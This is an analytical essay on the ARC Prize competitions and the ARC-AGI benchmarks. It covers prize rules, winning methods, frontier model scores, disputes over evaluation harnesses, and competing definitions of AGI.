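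The change may reflect a judgement ARC Prize's leaders had made in January. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that reaching 85% on the puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but doing so efficiently still required new ideas. If that was right, a large prize for the highest score would mostly have paid for engineering. Paying for a good explanation was a more direct way to get ideas, and other researchers could use the explanation even if the program it described was no longer the best.

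This moved the contest further from the gap definition. In 2025, ARC Prize offered 70% of its prize money for reaching 85%. Under the June rules, that threshold accounted for about 21% of the money in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and judges' opinions accounted for 39%. Press coverage didn't always make this clear. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the grand prize after scoring 91.25%, but didn't mention the write-up.

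Under the June rules, the $150,000 bonus would go to the first eligible program to reach 85%. According to Faisal, four teams reached that score and shared the money. The general rules allow this, because ARC Prize awards all prizes "at the sole discretion" of its organisers and can give more or fewer than it advertised.

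## What did the competitions produce?

The first ARC-AGI contest ran on Kaggle in 2020. Chollet then held two "ARCathons" with Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, before the ARC Prize began in 2024. In the table, results up to 2024 come from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), those for 2025 from Chollet and colleagues, and those for 2026 from Faisal.

| Contest | Test | Teams | Prize money | Top score on private tasks |
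|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Kaggle | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | $20,000 offered | 20% |
| 2022, ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | – | $100,000 offered | – |
| 2023, ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | – | $100,000 offered | 33% |
| 2024, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | $137,500 paid | 53.5% (55.5% without open code) |
| 2025, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | $137,500 paid | 24.03% |
| 2026, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 in both 2026 contests | nearly $1 million paid in all | 91.25% |
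| 2026, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | (see above) | (see above) | 72.56% |

The top score fell in 2025 because that year's benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, is harder than ARC-AGI-1. The winning team, NVARC, had improved on the program that won in 2024.

In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and Chen came second.

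The four teams shared the $150,000 bonus for passing 85%. Faisal doesn't give the split, but equal shares would be $37,500 each. Under the June rules, Chen would also have earned $75,000 for first place, $15,000 for second place on ARC-AGI-3 and, if the "grand prize" he won was the one for the best write-up, another $275,000. With an equal share of the bonus, his total would be $402,500. Faisal puts Chen's winnings at roughly $450,000, so either the shares were unequal or Chen won another award, perhaps for a paper.

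### Searching through small programs

The 2020 winner, who used the name icecuber, wrote a brute-force program that tried every combination of simple grid operations up to some length and kept those that reproduced the examples. Chollet had suggested much the same approach in 2019.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A language with 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs but a trillion six-step ones. Better languages helped, because a rule that takes six steps in one language may take two in another. Agnis Liukis reached 40% this way in 2024, matching the second-place team's score.

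In 2020, no entry based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, scored above 1%. Later language models could write code, and a model trained on a lot of code can propose likely programs instead of trying every possible one. In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, then correct the most promising failures. He reached 43% on the separate leaderboard for commercial models.

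Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Jeremy Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he read Greenblatt's account and wondered how much further the models could go. He found a cheaper improvement, an evolutionary search in which he kept the best attempts and prompted the model to improve on them, and reached 53.6% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

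### Training on each puzzle

A language model normally stops learning when its developers finish training it. Test-time training makes it learn again for every puzzle:

1. The developers take a pretrained model and train it further on a large collection of ARC-like puzzles. One such collection contains 400,000.
2. When a hidden puzzle arrives, the program makes extra practice material out of its few examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colours.
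3. The program adjusts the model's parameters until it does well on this practice material.
4. The adjusted model writes out the answer grid directly, without first stating a rule.
5. The program discards the adjustments and goes on to the next puzzle.

In 2024, ARC Prize gave four commercial models the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles directly, without test-time training. Chollet and colleagues report that scores on the semi-private set ranged from 4.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 18% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, introduced test-time training to the contests in 2023 and reached 33%. They reached 55.5% in 2024 but won no prize because they kept their program secret.

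A team called the ARChitects won first prize, scoring 53.5% with a model of eight billion parameters. To choose between candidate answers, their program showed the model altered versions of the same puzzle and preferred answers that stayed the same across them, on the assumption that a model that has found the real rule will give the same answer when the grid is rotated.

Test-time training and program search tend to solve different puzzles. Neither had scored much above 40% alone by the end of 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, and the top entries combined them. The $50,000 first prize for papers went to a study of these combinations.

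Test-time training fits Chollet's theory in one respect, because the system learns something new during the test. The first step, practising on 400,000 other puzzles, fits it badly, since under Chollet's formula that practice counts as experience and lowers the score. A person who solves a puzzle after seeing three examples has had no such practice.

### Refinement loops

In their report on 2025, Chollet and colleagues called the refinement loop the year's defining theme. In this loop, a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats. In the red-and-blue puzzle described earlier, "move red three squares to the right" fails on the second example, which shows that the direction varies.

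Berman's 2025 system wrote its proposals as English instructions. Another entrant, E. Pang, used Python and saved useful code in a library to draw on in later proposals. SOAR, the runner-up for the paper prize, also trained its language model on records of its own searches, which made it better at searching.

Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, since it improves a model's parameters step by step. This makes the category broad enough to include nearly every successful entry since 2024, so it explains little about why some entries beat others.

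NVARC won in 2025 by adding many artificial puzzles to the ARChitects' 2024 method. Its computing cost was about 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second, with 16.53%, after replacing their model with one that fills in blanked-out squares and then repeatedly revises its answer.

### Very small networks

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper prize with the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each round, it updates the notes several times based on the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It stops after at most 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

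CompressARC, which won third prize for papers, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It starts as a random network, and training moves it towards the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids. The same network fills in the missing answer. I. Liao and A. Gu designed it on the assumption that the shortest description would contain the puzzle's rule. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on a single graphics card, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

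These scores are low, but CompressARC probably comes closest of all the winning systems to what Chollet's formula rewards. Its only experience is one puzzle, so anything it can do beyond that must come from its design or from learning during the test.

Other small systems are cheap but not quite as strict. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The network learns from the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It also learns a separate label for each puzzle, which lets it share what it has learned across puzzles. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

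*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that uses no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, and uses hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's winning 2025 entry, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard.

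By the end of the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

### Coding agents

Frieder describes a coding agent that competed in both 2026 contests. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. This one was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that anyone can download, running inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

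For ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle independently, each in its own folder. Each writes a program that should turn the example inputs into the outputs, tests it, and corrects it. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The method is Greenblatt's, with much better programming and the refiner's review added.

For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tests guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time. It saves to files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and any scripts it might reuse. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game it can no longer see its early moves. The agent can still read the files, so it doesn't have to use actions to repeat an experiment.

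Playing the hidden games doesn't change the model's parameters. The model stores everything it learns during play in the text it is reading and the files it keeps. Whether that counts as acquiring a skill is partly a matter of taste, but Chollet's formula doesn't depend on where a system stores what it learns.

Frieder's team spent much of its effort making the model fit in memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes, and the contest machines had 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. Some of the model's parameters are grouped into blocks called "experts", and the model uses only a few of these blocks at a time. The team removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. They also trained a small helper model to guess the next few words, which the large model could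 check faster than it could write them.

The team practised on recordings of its own agents at work. For one of its final entries in each contest, it trained the parameters in advance with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, the program switched to these parameters after six of its nine hours.

The system's best scores on the public leaderboards were 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for these scores.

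Tufa Labs won the June milestone on ARC-AGI-3 with a simpler approach. Its agent, The Duck, used a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running short pieces of Python. The agent could view the game as a picture, as text, or through a tool that zoomed in on one region, and it dropped its oldest messages to make room for new ones. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played worse with tools they had built by hand than when it improvised.

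The agents in second and third place looked at pictures of the board and chose their next few moves without writing code. The third-place agent had an elaborate system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but scored best with it switched off.

Progress on the games was fast. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that an earlier Tufa Labs agent won a trial contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. The games and the scoring have changed since then, so the 72.56% from December 2026 isn't strictly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for those changes to explain.

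### Why nobody won the $700,000

The best entry scored 72.56%, well short of the 100% required for the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% outside the contest with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, but it couldn't compete because contest programs run offline and winners have to publish their code. OpenAI would have had to give the model away to win the $700,000 prize, which is far less than a leading commercial model earns.

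Even with OpenAI's permission, the model would have faced the contest's computing limits. ARC Prize spent $26,000, or about $470 per game, testing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness. A contest entry that plays the 55 private games one after another has less than ten minutes for each, whereas the people who tested the games had at least 20. Entrants can play several games at once, as Frieder's system does, but the games must then share a single graphics processor.

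The unclaimed prize therefore shows that open systems on small computers couldn't yet play every game, but it is weak evidence of what machines in general can do. ARC Prize has misread an unclaimed prize before. In early December 2024, it said that ARC-AGI-1 remaining unbeaten after five months of competition was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist." Later that month, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, using far more computing than the contest allowed.

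The open systems were not far behind, though. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is slightly more than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness, according to Faisal. But the two systems played different hidden games, and Tufa Labs had spent months adapting its system to this one test, so the scores don't show that its model is as capable as OpenAI's.

### New ideas or better models?

In December 2024 ARC Prize said that its competition had helped to cause a "massive vibe shift" in AI research, away from the view that larger language models would be enough for AGI. Its examples of the new direction were Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof and OpenAI's o1.

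The dates make this hard to believe. ARC Prize launched on 11 June 2024, DeepMind published AlphaProof in July, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. Both companies must have been working on these systems before the prize existed. Chollet had been criticising deep learning since 2017 and could have influenced them, but that influence would have come from his papers rather than the prize money.

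Chollet and colleagues make a more modest and more convincing claim about test-time training. They acknowledge that Cole and Osman were using it in 2023, and say only that ARC Prize made it popular. If a contest deserves credit for encouraging the idea itself, it is the ARCathon, which offered about a tenth as much prize money as ARC Prize.

The best evidence in the prize's favor is how often entrants built on one another's work. NVARC started from the ARChitects' program, which the ARChitects had to publish to win, and Case and Danger then combined NVARC's program with their own. Berman started from Greenblatt's post. No prize rule had required Greenblatt to write it, but the contest gave both of them a reason to work on the puzzles. MindsAI kept its method secret, but its high score prompted other teams to develop their own versions.

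The prize also attracted people. By the end of 2024, the organisers knew of seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC-AGI. The number of papers entered rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. But paper awards also grew from $75,000 to $450,000 between the last two contests, which may explain some of the increase, and the totals don't show how many papers contained new ideas.

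Better base models, the pretrained models that teams download and adapt, probably explain most of the jump from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2. The contest offered similar hardware in both years, so faster computers can't account for it. Tufa Labs attributed its progress on ARC-AGI-3 to better base models and to models that could process images. The companies that make base models, such as Alibaba, which developed Qwen, weren't competing for the prize and presumably didn't build them to solve ARC puzzles.

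The best entry of 2026 scored about 56 percentage points higher than the network that reached 35.69% from scratch, which gives a rough idea of how much base models contributed. Part of the difference comes from the extra effort put into pretrained models, which most of the strongest teams used, and part may come from those models having already trained on many similar puzzles. Still, I would be surprised if better methods alone could have taken the 2025 programs anywhere near 85%.

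The same comparison also contains the best evidence for new ideas. In 2026, a network with no pretraining beat the 2025 winner's score by more than 11 points, even though that winner started from a pretrained model. The scores come from different hidden sets, but that is unlikely to explain so large a lead. The network didn't use a base model, so somebody must have found a better way to learn from a small number of puzzles.

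### Uses beyond the puzzles

If the contests produced general methods for learning, those methods should be useful for something other than ARC-AGI. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that developers had since built the kind of scaffolding, or harness, that succeeded on ARC-AGI-2 into coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The tools may not have got it from the contest, though, because programmers were refining programs until they passed tests long before then. Frieder's system shows influence in the opposite direction, since it ran on Codex.

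Chollet and colleagues cite a refinement loop that Hsu used to produce new results in quantum physics. This shows that such loops are useful outside ARC, but not that ARC Prize contributed to the results. They also admit that the harnesses they had seen for commercial models were specific to one domain, and that the method needs some way to check whether an answer is right. An ARC puzzle always comes with worked examples to check against, but a decision such as whether to change careers does not.

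Test-time training has spread less than its supporters hoped. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues expected it, or something derived from it, to become popular in commercial products from 2026. They also warned that it would be hard to build into products, because a company would have to keep a separately adjusted model for every task. By 2026 even a leading contest entry, Frieder's, had its agents learn during ARC-AGI-3 tasks by taking notes, a method that is much easier to offer to millions of customers.

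The Decoder offered another explanation for the rising scores, arguing that laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. The artificial puzzles behind the winning entries of 2024 and 2025 fit this explanation well, since a collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles has no obvious use beyond solving ARC puzzles.

Case and Danger ran one of the few direct tests of transfer. They adapted AlexNot to look for the equations behind measurements that change over time, and it recovered differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse and noisy data. They had to build a separate version, and the equations were already known, but the principle of searching for the shortest explanation carried over from coloured grids to scientific data.

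## What happened when the leading models reached human scores?

Commercial models can't enter ARC Prize's contests, but between December 2024 and September 2026 they overtook the average person on all three ARC-AGI tests. This happened five years after the release of ARC-AGI-1, nine months after ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months after ARC-AGI-3. Only one model has matched the 100% score of the Foundation's human panels. It did so on ARC-AGI-3, using a harness whose fairness people dispute.

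### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Both scores exceeded the 60.2% that crowd workers had averaged on the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts each.

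The higher score cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle, while the crowd workers received $10 for trying five puzzles. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well for around $12 per puzzle, though much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel.

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it gave the model practice that the crowd workers never had. OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

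ARC-AGI-1 has since become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to 20 November 2026, lists ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at exactly 98.5%. The tie suggests that one or two faulty or ambiguous puzzles account for most of the missing points.

### ARC-AGI-2 in fifteen months

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and the public reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). Spending more didn't help much at first. In ARC Prize's comparison of reasoning models from mid-2025, o3-pro cost $7.55 per task and scored 4.9%, while o3 cost 83 cents and scored 6.5%.

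| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness | 75% (public puzzles) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% |
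| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The 37.6% and 54% figures come from ARC Prize's review of 2025. Poetiq, an AI startup, builds software around other companies' models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq reached 75% by changing its prompts and code, for less than $8 per task. The average person solves between 60% and 75% of ARC-AGI-2, depending on how one counts.

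Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the Foundation noticed that the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to the numbers 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model must have learned these colour assignments in training.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce such practice in bulk. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, and checks its answers automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process until the model has seen millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle will then probably resemble at least one of them, even if nobody has leaked it.

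Models with similar scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can score very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.4%. If puzzle scores still measured a general ability to learn, the two models should do about equally well on the games. This comparison is only suggestive, because ARC Prize's table doesn't name the harness behind each result, and the harness can greatly affect scores on the games.

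### The games, from March to July 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by Sol's score of 7.8%, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in the mathematics of networks, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. After examining its attempts, they concluded that much of its confusion came from the official harness.

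OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages before they reply. The harness showed Sol its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it discarded the private messages after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again before the next one.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 64 by 64 squares, so writing it out takes at least 4,096 characters, and at most 42 boards fit within the limit. On a level that takes 50 moves, the harness would drop the opening moves before the model reached the end.

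OpenAI ran the games again with two settings from its products ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the private messages from move to move, and compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

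Press coverage made the result look better than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the hidden ones. If the new settings had raised Sol's hidden score by the same factor as its public score, Sol would have scored about 22% on the hidden games, well below Opus 5.

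The Foundation has contradicted itself about which games are harder. Its technical paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which is consistent with the paper's description.

### Why the Foundation distrusted harnesses

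The Foundation had kept its official setup minimal because it wanted the leaderboard to measure how well a model handles tasks its developers hadn't prepared it for, and a harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

For the same reason, a high score on the public games alone is weak evidence of how a system would handle new ones. NVIDIA and *Schema* each presented a system built for ARC-AGI-3 and reported results only on the public games.

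Before the launch, the Foundation had also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, including games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its designers know doesn't carry over to games they don't.

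That conclusion is too strong for these two results. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness carried over almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another. The experiment shows that harnesses are unreliable, which justifies testing them on hidden games but not excluding them all.

The Duke harness contained no hints about particular games, either. It let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves, so the model didn't have to keep every board in view. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the harness's designers, and her colleagues later won first place in the 2026 paper contest for giving a model a complete, searchable history of what it had seen and done.

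After OpenAI published its results, Chollet narrowed his restrictions. He said harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were still off limits, but companies could use general settings that they offered to all their customers and hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

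ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the bare setup already treated the two companies unequally.

In the spring, the Foundation had already written in *ARC-AGI-3* that it expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial products, as chain-of-thought prompting had. Researchers first prompted models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. Similarly, customers can now get both retained reasoning and compaction by changing a setting.

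### Two scores for one model

In September, the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing long conversations, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The Foundation ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

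| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

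The 99.9% that made headlines is the best of six results. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column could easily be luck. Each of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 maximum that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for one run.

The Standard harness keeps a model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning. With this harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low reasoning effort. One plausible explanation is that the model reasons in its notes when private reasoning is off, but does some of that reasoning in private at low effort, so the harness discards it.

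Even with reasoning off, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If there was little private reasoning to retain, retaining it can hardly explain that gain, and better handling of long histories probably explains more of it.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The headline is only partly right. OpenAI had already used the same two settings in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games. They raised Sol's score by 25 points. Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by more than that under either setup, even though Astra was playing hidden games that Sol had found harder.

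Leaked games are also an unlikely explanation. ARC Prize relies on companies agreeing not to keep the semi-private games, which is an imperfect safeguard. But a model that had memorised the games shouldn't lose 37 points because a harness discarded its reasoning from a few moves earlier.

The newest models show the same pattern. The table combines Faisal's figures with ARC Prize's leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't list the harness, but its scores for the OpenAI and Google models match Faisal's figures for the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is therefore probably an adapter score too.

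| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 99.1% on the leaderboard. With the adapters, the four models in the table are within three points of one another, so ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. With the Standard harness, they are more than 30 points apart and the order changes, putting Anthropic's model first.

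### Which setup is closer to the definition?

The Foundation has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because customers choosing between models and researchers tracking them over time want every model to face the same conditions. The Foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this harness, with only its own notes.

The gap definition compares people with machines, but the people who tested these games kept their memory between moves. Most people would presumably do much worse if their memory were erased after each move and they had only the notes they had chosen to write, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

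ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as far as possible, so that neither has extra information or context. The Provider Adapter fits that policy better because it gives the model memory without adding anything so different from the human test as a code interpreter. ARC Prize leaves code tools off unless it announces otherwise.

The match isn't perfect, because compaction gives the model a written summary and the human testers had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so it has to trust that the hidden part contains only the model's own thoughts about the game. The Standard harness is easier to audit because all the notes are visible.

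Giving the model code tools makes its test less like the one people took. The Foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness built by one of its early testing partners, which let the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The Foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

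That is right if the aim is to compare Astra's move count with a person's. But the gap definition depends only on whether there are still tasks that people find easy and machines can't do. A machine that finishes a game by writing its own software has still finished it, and no designer wrote that software for it.

### Fewer moves than people

The Foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It still distinguishes people from systems that search by brute force, but Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

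Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It used a shorthand, invented as it went along, to record the objects on the board, their positions and the rules it had worked out. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. With rules in that form, a model can predict the consequences of a move before making it, and the scoring doesn't count thinking.

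The human baseline may also be easier to beat than it sounds. Testers had a time limit and earned $5 for finishing a game, however many moves they took, so they had a reason to try keys quickly rather than stop and think. Neither the testers nor the models were told how they would be scored, but the models had no time pressure.

In Chollet's terms, Astra needed little experience inside each game. His formula also includes what a system knew beforehand, which outsiders cannot measure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that little was known about how the system works. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he found Astra's shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating", but he called its robustness the key open question.

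People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for finishing. Since they finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, that comes to roughly $35 per finished game, and it would be more for the harder hidden ones. The Foundation also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain costs 0.067 cents per game, but this overstates people's advantage because it compares the cost of energy alone with a company's retail price.

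### Why the Foundation did not call Astra AGI

In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt called the model the best the Foundation had tested and a "meaningful step change". In its own post, the Foundation praised the result just as warmly but did not draw OpenAI's conclusion.

Its main reason was that the test was narrow. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal that a player either reaches or doesn't. Many tasks in life, such as planning a wedding or calming an angry customer, have no fixed rules to discover and no final screen to confirm success. Marcus similarly predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

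The Foundation could also say it had been consistent, because it warned at the March launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system was AGI. It also expected that an AGI could solve the games with the Standard harness, which no model, including Astra, had done by December 2026. This second reason is weaker, because that harness has little resemblance to the conditions people played under.

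In 2024, Chollet denied that o3 was AGI because it failed puzzles that people found very easy. With Astra, the Foundation argued instead from what the games leave out. It had good reason to doubt that the gap was closed, but it didn't give a counterexample by naming an everyday task that the model fails.

### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, the Foundation said it was also exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself.

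This choice reflects how the Foundation sees the past year. Faisal reports that its December review credited frontier AI with the ability to work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The review gave the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example, and thought it used the same abilities as the games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. The Foundation thinks AI still lacks the ability to come up with a problem or concept that nobody has formalised.

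It is less clear whether people find invention easy. Almost anyone can make up a new game for a child, but very few people can improve an AI system or invent a branch of mathematics. ARC-AGI-4 can keep measuring the gap between ordinary people and computers if it tests the everyday kind of invention, but most of the public would also fail a test of the rarer kind.

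## How do definitions based on expert performance differ?

If ARC-AGI-4 rewards inventions that few people could make, ARC Prize will move closer to its rivals, who compare machines with skilled people rather than with the general public. That comparison is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it to mean systems that could work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

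### OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also makes a promise that depends on this definition. It says OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A project would typically count as close if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

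To keep that promise, somebody has to decide what "most" means. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that pay 60% of all wages but employ only 30% of workers. It outperforms people at most of the valuable work if we count wages, but not if we count workers. It also matters whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI meant to leave it out, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

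"Outperform humans" is also getting harder to interpret, because many professionals now use AI at work. If they keep using it during the comparison, an AI system may have to beat a person who is using that same system. Morris and colleagues leave open whether tests should allow this, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task.

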